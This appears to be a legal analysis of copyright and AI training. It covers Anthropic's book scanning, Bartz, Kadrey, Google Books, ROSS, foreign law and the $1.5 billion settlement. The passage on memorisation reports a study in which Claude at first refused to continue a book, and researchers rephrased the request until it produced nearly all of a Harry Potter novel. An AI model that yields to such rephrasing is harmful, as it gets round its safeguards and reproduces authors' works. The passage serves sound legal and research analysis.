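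Destroying the printed books clearly helped Anthropic. Alsup mentioned it under the first and third fair use factors, and again when he weighed all four. He wrote that the format change was "even more clearly transformative" than the uses in *Texaco*, *Sony* and the Google Books case, where the number of copies had increased by at least one. But courts found the copying in *Sony* and Google Books fair, so an extra copy doesn't by itself rule out fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of Alsup's ruling attributes the result on the purchased books to the lack of redistribution, and doesn't list destruction among the reasons.

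If Anthropic had kept the paper in a warehouse, it could not have argued that scanning saved space, but it could still have argued that the scans made the books searchable. Although it would have had an extra copy of each book, a sealed box of loose pages is no substitute for a book that someone might otherwise buy. Alsup would probably still have ruled for Anthropic, though the case would have been closer. The Internet Archive also kept its paper originals out of circulation, and it lost because it lent the scans to the public.

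Donating or reselling the books would have been riskier. The first-sale doctrine would have allowed Anthropic to pass on the printed copies, but the company would have kept the scans, so Alsup could no longer have said that the scans had replaced them.

Suppose one company buys a textbook for $50, scans it without damage and sells it to a second company for $45. The second does the same, and so on until ten companies have scans. Each company lawfully owned the book when it scanned it, but together they have made ten permanent copies from one printed book. A judge who considered the effect of widespread copying would have good reason to worry about the author's market. Destroying the book after the first scan prevents its resale, so the next company has to find another copy.

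If Anthropic had scanned a second-hand book and then donated it, it would have gained a permanent copy without taking one out of circulation. That weakens the comparison with a buyer who keeps a book on a shelf, even though Anthropic could fairly have answered that a single donation only returns the book to the market it came from. The library that received the book might also never have bought a new one.

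Section 108 of the Copyright Act lets libraries and archives make a small number of copies for purposes such as preservation and replacement, as the Second Circuit noted in *Hachette*. Alsup didn't rely on it, and it is too narrow to be much help to a company scanning millions of books for its own use.

Anthropic therefore had a legal incentive to discard the paper, but not a proven legal duty. The difference may matter little in practice to another company deciding what to do with its books, because a cautious lawyer would tell it to follow the arrangement that Alsup approved and recycle the paper, even if keeping or donating it might also be lawful.

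## Whether buying a book permits training on it

Buying a second-hand paperback doesn't give the buyer a licence to scan it or train a model on it, so Anthropic needed another justification for every copy its engineers made between the scan and the finished model. It again relied on fair use. Alsup agreed, but his reasons did not include the saved space and searchability that had justified the scans.

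Payment played little part in the ruling either. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup ruled that copying books to train Claude was fair because of what a language model does with text. That reasoning applies equally to bought and stolen books. In *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, the Authors Guild, a leading American writers' organisation, also describes the ruling as covering books "however obtained". Buying the books gave Anthropic the right to keep the copies it trained from, as the table shows.

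| Source of the book | If training is fair use | If training is not fair use |
|---|---|---|
| Bought and scanned | Anthropic may keep the scan and train on it | Anthropic may keep the scan but needs a licence to train on it |
| Pirated | The training copies are lawful, but the library copy infringes | Both infringe |

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gave payment even less weight in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from shadow libraries and training its Llama models on them. Alsup had treated Anthropic's downloading as a separate use from training. Chhabria disagreed with him by name and held that Meta's downloads shared the transformative purpose of the training. On his view, a company that pirates a book purely for training may have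 nearly as strong a fair use defense as one that buys it, unless its downloads help sustain the pirate libraries.

### Why Alsup found the training fair

Alsup described training as mapping the statistical relationships between fragments of text so that the finished model can respond to new text with text of its own. People buy novels to read, but Anthropic used them to build a tool that writes. Alsup called this use "exceedingly transformative", so the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, favored Anthropic.

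The authors introduced the comparison with human readers. They argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to refuse permission. Alsup replied that authors can't stop people from learning from their books. A reader may have to pay to get a book, but he called it "unthinkable" to charge her again each time she rereads it, remembers it or draws on it in her own writing.

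The authors also objected that Anthropic wanted the model to absorb the creative parts of their work. Alsup replied that a person who memorises the modern classics and then writes in a blend of their styles does not infringe copyright, because copyright protects an author's expression and not the methods or principles a reader can learn from it.

Comparing training to human reading is a good argument against letting authors own what others learn from them, but a weaker one for copying, since people can read without making copies. Chhabria also rejected the comparison, because nobody reads a book by guessing missing words billions or trillions of times. But he found Meta's training highly transformative anyway, so the ruling on the first fair use factor doesn't depend on the comparison.

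Under the third factor, the authors argued that Anthropic had copied entire books and that it could have trained on other books, or on none. Alsup thought the second argument was stronger, but answered that the copying had to be reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary. A model needs so much text, he reasoned, that using any one book was about as reasonable as using the next. By that reasoning, an individual author could never show that her own book was unnecessary. The second factor favoured the authors, as it had for the scans, but Alsup gave it little importance.

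### Lost licences and missing output

The authors said that unlicensed training deprived them of fees. Alsup assumed that a market in training licences could develop, but he didn't count the loss against Anthropic because, in his view, copyright law doesn't reserve that market for authors.

Chhabria reached the same conclusion and explained it better. Suppose Anthropic would have paid an author $50 (an invented figure) for permission to train on her novel. If a judge counts the missing $50 as market harm, then every copier who might have paid for permission has caused harm, and the fourth factor always favours the copyright owner. Courts avoid this circularity by disregarding lost fees when the use is transformative. But this rule can also be circular, because a judge must first decide that the use is transformative, which may be the point in dispute.

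*Kadrey* also contains some support for Anthropic's complaint that licensing was impractical. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences and approached several major publishers. Some apparently ignored it, only one offered a price, and publishers generally did not hold the rights. Chhabria was not persuaded that the technology would stop without free books. He expected companies that stand to earn billions to find a way to pay, and noted that a developer who loses on fair use will often just have to buy a licence.

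The authors never claimed that Claude had given a user a copy or close imitation of their books, and this probably mattered more than the argument over fees. Anthropic used software to filter what users sent to the model and what it sent back, and Alsup wrote that the record showed no infringing text reaching users. He relied on this under the first, third and fourth fair use factors, and said twice that infringing output would make a different case. His ruling is therefore about a company that copies books internally and doesn't distribute the copies.

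### The objections to Alsup's ruling

The Authors Guild said it had no doubt that an appeals court would reverse the decision on training. The settlement ended the case before any appeals court could consider the decision.

The Guild's best argument concerns *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol based on a photograph. The Court treated transformation as a matter of degree, which a judge must weigh against the commercial nature of the use. Alsup considered Anthropic's commercial motive when he discussed the scans, but he didn't mention it when he analyzed training under the first factor. Chhabria did weigh Meta's commercial motive, including a forecast of at least $460 billion in revenue over ten years, and still decided the first factor in Meta's favor. The omission probably didn't change Alsup's result on that factor,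 but the Guild also had a point when it said his finding of transformation strongly influenced how he decided the other factors.

Two of its other complaints are weaker. It accused Alsup of insisting on ruling before the authors had a full record of market harm, but Anthropic had asked for the early ruling, and Alsup assumed the harm in the authors' favour. It also said that he had ignored an existing market in training licences, but more evidence of licensing deals wouldn't have helped, because he thought the authors had no legal right to that income.

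The U.S. Copyright Office had already taken a more cautious position than either judge. Its pre-publication report on generative AI training, released in May 2025, concluded that some training uses may be fair and others not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). Much like the Guild, the Office thought lost licensing income should count against developers where they can obtain licences, or probably could. It also doubted the comparison with human learning, because people remember books imperfectly while a developer starts from exact copies. The report doesn't bind judges, but it gives a court that disagrees with Alsup a respectable source to cite.

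### Market dilution

The most serious challenge to Alsup came from Chhabria, even though he ruled for Meta. He expected training on copyrighted works without permission to be illegal in many circumstances, because of what he called market dilution. A model trained on books can help people produce enormous numbers of competing books with little time or skill. Those books can take sales from the originals, or make the originals hard to find in an online shop, without copying a sentence.

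He expected the damage to vary with the author and the kind of writing. He thought readers who want Agatha Christie's novels would keep buying them, but large numbers of machine-written mysteries could keep the next Christie from being noticed. He thought gardening guides and news reports were probably more vulnerable than most novels, partly because they depend less on the author's creativity.

Chhabria said the harm should be measured against a world in which language models exist but developers haven't trained them on copyrighted books. As an invented example, suppose a gardening guide sells 1,000 copies a year. If guides written with a model trained only on out-of-copyright books would take 100 of those sales, and guides written with a model trained on copyrighted books too would take 300, the harm from the copying is the difference, 200 sales.

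Alsup had considered the same prediction and assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. He compared the authors' complaint to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, copyright exists to encourage new works and doesn't protect authors from competition. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because, unlike a schoolchild, a single user of a language model can produce countless books. The judges therefore disagreed more about the law than about the facts. If a higher court decides that dilution counts, it can rely on Alsup's own assumption about competing works, and the fourth factor would no longer favour Anthropic.

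The argument would be harder to rebut because Anthropic wanted Claude to write as compellingly as authors like these. Alsup also accepted that Claude could help weaker writers produce equally well-written works in the same categories.

There are still good reasons to doubt the theory. Copyright has never protected a novelist from other people's original novels in her genre, yet under Chhabria's approach a book that infringes nothing can help make the software that generated it unlawful. Matthew Sag, a law professor whose work Chhabria cited, thinks only infringing output should count. Chhabria answered that earlier courts could ignore this kind of competition because each case involved a single rival work, or a tool that could only lead people back to the originals. That seems to describe the past cases correctly, but judges would still have to decide how many lawful competitors are too many.

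Proving dilution is also difficult. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs left it out of their complaint and their own motion, and one of their experts discussed it only briefly. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales shortly after Llama 3's release. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and had no evidence for the right one, and he limited the ruling to those thirteen authors.

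Meta's win was more substantive than the Authors Guild (2025) suggested when it attributed the result to "technical grounds, a matter of procedure". Chhabria rejected the plaintiffs' main theory, lost licence fees, on the merits, and a failure of evidence isn't a technicality. His remarks about dilution, however, weren't necessary to the result, so later judges can treat them as advice.

### When a model can recite a book

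The plaintiffs in both California cases argued that models memorise books. Alsup assumed they were right and still found the training fair, because any copies inside the model served a transformative purpose and stayed there. Chhabria had evidence from experts on both sides. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama reproduce its training text and got no more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests on the model most prone to reproducing text.

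Research published since *Kadrey* was argued is less reassuring about famous books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each would produce the next 50 exactly. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of doing so, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each correct token. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the Meta case, the figure was only 0.13%. The Harry Potter result is therefore consistent with Chhabria's finding about the plaintiffs' books.

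In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested commercial services, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's newest model when the company asked Alsup for judgment. They supplied the opening of a book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. Claude refused at first, so they tried many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked. It then produced nearly 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word.

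The result casts doubt on Alsup's confidence that Anthropic's filters kept infringing text from users, at least when a user is determined to get it. It shows much less about the scanned books, because people have quoted Harry Potter across the web and shared pirated copies for decades, and Claude could have learned it without Project Panama. An author who could extract her own book from Claude would still have the kind of case that Alsup said was not before him.

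Memorisation may matter even if nobody extracts a book's text from the model. If a model counts as a copy of a book, a company that lets the public download its models, as Meta does with Llama, is distributing copies. Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters on machines it controls and sells access, so that argument poses less legal risk to it in the United States.

### The first appeals court ruling on AI training

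On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on the use of copyrighted material to train AI, and it ruled against the AI company, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS, a start-up that closed in 2021, had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, to build a search tool for lawyers. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote the opinion for the Third Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

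The dispute was over headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write above each court opinion. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how ROSS hired a contractor to prepare about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and the courts found copying in 2,243 instances. ROSS trained its software on the memos. A lawyer could then type in a question and get back passages from public court opinions, but never the headnotes.

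ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes only inside a training process. The court accepted that this might make a slight difference, but called the use "minimally transformative, at best" because ROSS had used the headnotes to build a tool for finding the law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for, and hoped to replace Westlaw. ROSS had copied only about one in every 12,500 of Westlaw's headnotes, but this didn't help its case. It could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, and the court said that ease, unlike necessity, doesn't justify copying.

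ROSS's software only retrieved passages and generated no text, and according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Alsup had made the same distinction a year earlier, when the authors suing Anthropic cited the trial court's decision against ROSS. He preferred *White v. West Publishing*, a 2014 New York decision that found fair use. But that case was about legal publishers who put lawyers' briefs into searchable databases, which didn't generate text either, so it is a loose precedent for Claude.

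Some lawyers question how reliable this distinction is. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a post on Sag's website about the trial court's ruling, found it murky. After the appeal, Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance, that the reasoning would also apply to generative AI. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to knowledge, called the decision a disservice to fair use.

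The decision doesn't undermine Anthropic's strongest argument, that a novel and a general-purpose assistant have very different purposes. Those purposes are more alike when a customer asks Claude for a novel. The remark about ease is more awkward for Anthropic, because Alsup accepted that the company could have managed without books at a higher cost. A judge who followed the Third Circuit might therefore say that Anthropic used books for convenience, although the Third Circuit was much stricter on this point because it had found so little transformation.

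For now, only one trial judge has ruled that a company may train on books it buys and scans. A district judge's order binds the parties but no other judge or court, as Chhabria showed within two days. The Third Circuit's decision doesn't bind federal courts in California, where appeals go to the Ninth Circuit and then the Supreme Court. On 5 November, Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had still not settled the question.

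### The EU, the UK and Japan

Some other countries have statutes on this that make a purchase matter more than it does under American law. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts for patterns, provided they have lawful access and the rightsholder hasn't expressly reserved the right. A company that owns a book has a good claim to lawful access, unlike one that downloaded it from LibGen.

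For works online, the directive suggests that rightsholders opt out in machine-readable form, but a printed notice may be enough to reserve the rights in a printed book. Penguin Random House began adding one to its copyright pages in 2024. Older second-hand books have no such notice, so a company doing in Europe what Anthropic did might find them easier to use lawfully, unless the publisher had reserved its rights in a general declaration elsewhere. The directive would let the company keep the scans only for as long as the mining required.

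German courts have begun to define the limits of the copyright exception for text and data mining. In December 2025, an appeal court in Hamburg allowed the non-profit LAION to copy a photographer's picture while building a dataset for AI training. A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled against OpenAI over nine German songs. It found that the models' parameters contained the lyrics, that this was a reproduction, and that the mining exception didn't cover it. If higher courts adopt the Munich reasoning, a developer could lawfully scan and analyse a purchased book and still infringe copyright if its model's parameters contained the text.

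British law is stricter about the analysis itself, with an exception only for non-commercial research by someone with lawful access. A company like Anthropic would therefore need a licence to train in Britain on books it had bought, though it could avoid that requirement by training elsewhere. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025, Getty dropped its claim over training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. The judge held that an image model that doesn't store copies of its training pictures isn't an infringing copy of them. The Munich court reached the opposite result about song lyrics, partly because it found that the models in that case contained them.

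Japan is the most permissive of the three. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows copying for data analysis, including commercial analysis, when the aim isn't to enjoy the ideas or feelings a work expresses. The developer doesn't have to buy the book, and the author has no formal way to opt out. The exception doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs also excluded training that aims to make a model reproduce the expression of particular works, in 2024 guidance that doesn't bind the courts.

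| Place | Does buying the book help? | Can the author opt out? | Commercial training on scans of bought books |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, on Alsup's view | Only with the library copy | No | Fair use, if the output doesn't infringe |
| EU | Yes, as evidence of lawful access | Yes | Probably allowed if nobody has opted out, but not with a permanent library |
| UK | Not for commercial training | No need, since the company must have a licence | Needs a licence |
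| Japan | Not required | No | Generally allowed, unless it unreasonably harms the owner |

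## How Project Panama differs from Google Books

Google started scanning library books twenty years before Anthropic began buying second-hand ones, and Turvey had managed partnerships for Google's project before he ran Anthropic's. Both companies copied millions of books without asking the authors, and courts ruled that the scanning was fair use in both cases. But the projects differed in how they got their books and greatly in what they did with the paper and the scans.

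### How Google Books works

Judge Pierre Leval described Google's arrangement with research libraries in the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015). Under agreements that began in 2004, the libraries pick books from their collections and send them to Google. Google scans the pages without cutting the binding, extracts and indexes the text, and returns the book. It keeps the page images so that it can run better text-recognition software on them later, as Anthropic can with its PDFs. Each library may download scans only of the books it supplied. By 2015 the libraries had downloaded at least 2.7 million scans.

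Anyone can search Google Books for free. According to Google's *About the Library Project*, the public can read a whole book if it is out of copyright. For other books, Google shows only a few short extracts, called snippets, unless the rightsholder has agreed to more.

Google designed the snippets to be a poor substitute for the book. It divides each page into eight snippets, each three lines long on a 24-line page. A search for a word in a book shows at most three snippets, and repeating the search returns the same ones. Google permanently blocks one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It shows no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all the reader wanted. The authors who sued Google had researchers spend weeks trying to extract as much of their books as possible. The researchers never reached 16% of the text, and most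 of the snippets they found were not consecutive.

Google is still scanning library books. Penn Libraries, which signed an agreement with Google in autumn 2025, puts the total at more than 40 million volumes from 70 libraries, in over 500 languages. It is sending 350,000 items to a Google scanning centre in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and expects them to be online by autumn 2028. Google had already announced a total of more than 40 million books in 2019, though it credited publishers as well as libraries, so comparing the two totals is a poor measure of recent growth.

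Google had scanned more than 20 million books by 2015, an average of about 1.8 million a year. Anthropic's files include a proposal to scan up to two million books in six months. At that maximum, the scanning would have been more than twice as fast as Google's average.

A library may put a book in storage after Google returns it, rather than back on an open shelf. Purdue University sent Google more than 40,000 books between March 2022 and October 2023, according to Purdue Libraries' *The Google Library Project* (2024), choosing ones that were "no longer needed in print at its facilities". It then paused the scanning to sort books and move them to a repository. Such books still exist, though they may be less convenient to consult than before.

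### The two projects compared

| | Google Books | Project Panama |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the books | Loans from research libraries | Purchases from distributors and retailers, often of used copies |
| The paper afterwards | Goes back to the library | Contractors discard it |
| Library copies after scanning | The printed book, Google's scan and often the library's own scans | One scan |
| Who can use the scans | The public can search them, and can read books that are out of copyright | Anthropic's staff |
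| Security | Servers closed to the public internet, and contracts that bind the libraries | No evidence of leaks, but few internal limits on access |
| Main purpose | Helping people find books and information about them | Training language models and keeping a permanent library |
| Payment to authors | None for the scanning | No licence fee, and nothing from the sale of used copies |

The difference in the number of copies is larger than Alsup's order suggests. He wrote that in Google's case the number had gone up by "at least one". Many of Google's partner libraries pool their scans in HathiTrust, a digital library based at the University of Michigan. At the time authors sued it, HathiTrust kept four digital copies of each work, two on servers and two on backup tapes, and Google kept another. One printed book could therefore become six copies, including the original, while a book in Anthropic's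 library became one, not counting the copies made for training.

HathiTrust also guarded its copies much more closely than Anthropic, where hundreds of engineers could copy books from the central library. HathiTrust kept its servers in locked racks, and only nine people had keys. Anyone entering the data centres needed a keycard and had to pass a biometric check. Google stored its scans on the same protected systems as its own confidential information, and even the authors' security expert praised those systems.

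Security can affect whether copying is fair. The authors argued that hackers might steal Google's scans and destroy the market for their books. Leval thought the argument was sound in theory, but rejected it because Google had documented its precautions and the authors had little evidence against them. Alsup required less of Anthropic, accepting a lack of evidence that its scans were at risk even though the copier has to prove fair use.

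### What the courts allowed HathiTrust and Google to do

Thirteen universities announced HathiTrust in 2008. By the time of the appeal in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), it had 80 member institutions and more than ten million works, and by 2017 it had 128 members and 15.7 million volumes, according to EdSurge's *What Happened to Google's Effort to Scan Millions of University Library Books?* (2017). Judge Barrington Parker of the Second Circuit considered three uses of the scans in that case.

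The first was a search that showed users which pages of a book contained a word, and how often, without showing any text. Parker found this fair because a list of page numbers has almost nothing in common with the book, and HathiTrust couldn't produce the list without copying the whole book. The authors objected that they might one day have sold licences for searching. He answered that lost fees count against fair use only when the use substitutes for the original. Alsup and Chhabria later took the same approach to lost training licences.

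The second use gave the full text to people who are blind or otherwise unable to read print. Parker did not think this use was transformative, because authors write books for people to read. He approved it anyway, partly because Congress had named copying for blind readers as an example of fair use and partly because publishers supplied so few books in suitable formats.

HathiTrust's third proposed use was to let a library make a replacement if its copy was lost, destroyed or stolen and it couldn't buy another at a fair price. This is the use closest to Anthropic's format change, and the only one Parker didn't rule on. He saw no evidence that it would affect the suing authors' books, so he sent the question back to the trial court to decide whether they could bring the claim. Anthropic's position would have been weaker than a library's, because Anthropic destroyed its copies on purpose and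 could often have bought others.

The Google case raised two further issues because Google displayed some text and is a commercial company. Leval thought snippets helped people decide whether they needed a book. If a search for "Einstein" finds 39 mentions, a snippet may show that Einstein is the name of the author's cat. He accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales. For example, a student who only wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio might find "1921" in a snippet and not buy the biography. But copyright doesn't protect that fact, and Leval considered the loss too small to matter. He also thought the value of the search outweighed Google's general wish for profit. Google showed no advertisements to people using the tool and took no payment when they followed a link to buy a book.

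Leval also approved the copies that Google made for the libraries. He reasoned that a library could lawfully have scanned its own books to make them searchable, so it could hire Google to do the work. That reasoning would also help a company that hires contractors to scan its books, provided the company could lawfully have scanned them itself. The Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, complaining among other things that Google had used digital copies "To Pay Libraries". The Court declined to hear the case.

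Both rulings had limits. Leval warned that if Google had let the public read the digitised books, the authors' claim "would be strong", and the Internet Archive later lost a case for doing much the same. Neither court considered training a language model. Leval wrote favourably about data mining, such as a Google tool that tracks how often a phrase appears in books from different periods. An AI company can fairly cite that passage, but it doesn't permit anyone, even Google, to train on library scans. The rulings remain influential, and the legal database Go Syfert lists appeals courts that cited *HathiTrust* as recently as 2026.

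### The argument over the first copy

Anthropic relied on both cases at a hearing on 22 May 2025. Alsup asked its lawyers whether the Google decision had expressly held that the original copying at the universities was fair use, and whether the parties had argued the point. The question mattered most for the pirated books, because Anthropic hoped to justify copying them by their later use in training.

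The next day Anthropic (2025) answered yes to both questions in a short supplemental brief, which showed that the Authors Guild had raised the issue repeatedly. In the HathiTrust appeal, the Guild had argued that every scan a library made instead of buying a digital copy was a lost sale. In the Google appeal, it said that the trial judge should have assessed the scanning separately from the search tool, and it compared digitisation to photocopying. Google replied that nobody could assess the scanning "in a vacuum". Leval then found that making a digital copy "for the purpose of enabling a search" was highly transformative. Anthropic concluded that he had considered the Guild's argument and rejected it.

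Alsup rejected this argument in his June order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He read the two cases as involving copies with several uses, each of which needed its own justification. He also pointed out that the libraries already had authorised copies when Google began scanning. Google and the libraries had made their scans for particular fair uses and had protected them with technical measures and contracts. He found that none of this applied to Anthropic's pirated files.

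Anthropic was right about the narrow question Alsup had asked, since Leval did judge Google's scanning by what it made possible. But the same cases support Alsup's broader point. Leval considered search, snippets and the libraries' copies separately. Parker was stricter in a footnote to *HathiTrust*. The libraries had admitted that search required only the text, so he asked whether another use justified keeping the page images. He found one in access for disabled readers, some of whom need to enlarge a diagram or see the layout of a page. A court that looks for a separate justification for page images is unlikely to excuse a permanent library because some of its books were useful for training.

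The brief also blurred the difference between scanning a book and acquiring it when it said that the Second Circuit had rejected an "initial acquisition" theory. The Guild had complained that the libraries got digital copies without buying them, but the libraries were entitled to have the printed books that Google scanned. The ruling therefore has little bearing on a company that starts with a stolen file.

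Alsup cited *Google Books* in Anthropic's favour on the purchased books, to support his view that making a book searchable takes nothing from the author. The case supports him less than he implied, because Leval approved Google's scans largely for the information they gave the public, and only Anthropic's staff could search its library. Anthropic could point to a public benefit from Claude, but that benefit depends on the training, which Alsup had set aside when he approved the scans. Anthropic's own argument on this point was closer to *Google Books* than the one Alsup adopted.

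Alsup also compared the filters around Claude to Google's snippet limits, which kept people from using its search tool to read the books. The comparison was generous to Anthropic, because Google's opponents had spent weeks trying to get around its limits, while Alsup cited no similar test of Claude's filters.

### What the public and the authors got

Google's project is much more useful to readers. A historian can search millions of volumes for an obscure name and then find a library that holds the right book. Someone who asks Claude about the same name may get a good answer, but usually can't tell which books contributed to it. Google also let the libraries keep their books and gave them digital copies, while Anthropic's scans are of no direct use to anyone outside the company.

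Anthropic has the better record on paying for copies. Google scanned books that libraries had already bought, and gave the libraries digital copies in return. An author who mainly wants to limit how many people hold copies of her book might prefer Anthropic's approach, because it replaced each copy it bought with a single scan. But she would have earned nothing if Anthropic bought her book second-hand, whereas Google's search results sometimes link to a bookshop and may bring her a sale.

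Google negotiated a settlement that would have paid rightsholders and allowed it to make much more of each book available, but a judge rejected it in 2011 as unfair to authors who had taken no part in the talks. Paul Courant, who was involved in the early scanning, told EdSurge that the failure of this "universal bookstore-cum-library" was "a sadness". Google's free search tool survived, but rightsholders did not get the proposed payments.

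Much of what makes Google's project attractive also made it harder to defend. Google had to justify showing text to the public and giving scans to libraries, and prove that all the copies were secure. Anthropic avoided most of those arguments by keeping its scans private and throwing the paper away.

Anthropic told Alsup that it could, in theory, have borrowed books from a library as Google did. That would have preserved the books, but scanning would have cost more and Anthropic's legal position would have been weaker. It couldn't have defended a permanent library as a format change, because it would have had no print copies of its own to replace. It would have had to justify each scan by the training, and Alsup noted that training doesn't inherently require a company to keep its library copies forever. Google has a better reason to keep its scans, because it needs them every time someone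 searches.

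## What the settlement covered and which claims remain

Anthropic won on scanning and training in June 2025 but still faced a trial over the pirated books in its central library. Judge Alsup ruled that fair use did not cover those copies. He wrote in his class order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic was liable for a pirated copy even if it later bought and scanned a print copy of the book, though a jury might consider the purchase when setting damages.

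Formally, the June order only denied Anthropic's request to win the download claims without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, which went to authors and publishers, said the order had left those claims for trial. When Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval, he called the authors' case on the downloads strong but said success was not certain.

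### Which books the class covered

The plaintiffs wanted to represent both the copyright owners of pirated books and those of scanned books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025). Alsup certified only a class for books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had downloaded catalogues for both collections, with titles, authors and ISBNs, so the lawyers could work out whose books it had copied. Alsup left out Books3 because it had only filenames, some as unhelpful as "math", and about 5,000 of its files were empty or incomplete.

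He rejected the scanned-books class because, after his fair-use ruling, the path to recovery "peters out" for both scanning purchased books and training. One possible claim remained, because there was evidence that Anthropic had copied scanned books for purposes other than training. But the authors hadn't documented those copies precisely enough for a class action, and waiting for better evidence would have delayed the claims over pirated books. An individual author could still sue over those copies of scanned books, since refusing to certify a class doesn't decide whether the copying was lawful.

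The class Alsup did certify was enough to threaten the company. A copyright owner who registered a book in time can claim statutory damages, a sum for each work that doesn't depend on proving a loss. The minimum is $750, or $200 if the infringer reasonably believed the copying was fair, and the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000. For the 482,460 works eventually on the list, damages could range from about $96 million to $72 billion. Anthropic had warned of "ruinous" damages based on five million books, which would have come to $750 billion at the maximum. Alsup replied that appeals court precedent didn't let him refuse a class action on the grounds that the potential damages were enormous.

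### What Anthropic agreed to pay

Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the final terms in her July 2026 approval order. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion plus interest and gets none of it back if some copyright owners don't file claims. The payment is about $3,000 per work before costs, four times the $750 statutory minimum.

The lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. The judge awarded them $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund, because the larger sum would have paid them nearly seven times the normal value of their time. She also allowed $2.6 million for past expenses, reserved $18.2 million for future ones, and awarded $15,000 to each of the three class representatives. That leaves about $1.378 billion before interest, which is $2,855 per work if divided among all the listed works, or $3,127 if divided among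 the 440,490 works claimed by April. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, so a novelist might receive about $1,500.

Entangled Text's *Owner of 26 Don't Sweat the Small Stuff books sues Anthropic* (2026) reported on 22 November that the first payments, about 70% of each award, were due that week. That share fits the settlement's payment schedule, which required Anthropic to pay 70% of the total ($1.05 billion of $1.5 billion) by late September 2026 and the rest a year later.

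The Works List, the official list of books in the settlement, has far fewer entries than the seven million files Anthropic downloaded. Some files were duplicates. Others were of books that had no ISBN or Amazon number, or whose owners hadn't registered them with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, joined others in asking to widen the list. Judge Martínez-Olguín refused, but noted that owners of books not on the list keep their right to sue.

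### How the settlement treats the scans

Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, unless a court order or a legal duty to preserve evidence requires it to keep them. It can keep its scans of purchased books, even of titles it had also pirated, because those scans were made from paper copies. One objector asked the court to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books, but Judge Martínez-Olguín answered that this went beyond the settlement.

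The release, the part of a settlement in which claimants give up their right to sue, covers Anthropic's past "torrenting" and "scanning, retention, and use" of works on the Works List. An author whose novel was both pirated and scanned therefore gave up her past claims over the scan too, unless a rightsholder opted the book out. According to the court's notice, the release doesn't cover scanned books that aren't on the list.

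| How Anthropic got the book | Payment | Past claims over a scan | Files it must destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LibGen or the mirror, on the Works List, and also bought in print | Yes, as a pirated book | Given up | The pirated file but not the scan |
| From LibGen or the mirror, but off the list | No | Kept, if Anthropic also scanned it | The pirated file |
| From Books3 only | No | Kept, if Anthropic also scanned it | None |
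| Bought in print only | No | Kept | None |

The release also covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and excludes anything Claude produces. It gives Anthropic no licence to scan or train on any book. If the company trained a new model in 2026 on a scan it made in 2024, the author could sue over the new copies, and Anthropic would have to defend them as fair use. Leaving out future claims helped the settlement win approval, since the judge in the failed Google Books settlement had objected to releasing them. The payment per work was also about ten times the most that the Google Books settlement had offered for a book.

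The release probably doesn't cover Bartz's *The Spare Room*, which Anthropic apparently scanned but didn't pirate. She had already sued over the scanning and lost, though, and the final judgment dismissed the case with prejudice, which normally prevents a plaintiff from bringing the same claim again. A novelist who was never a party to the case could still try to sue over scanning.

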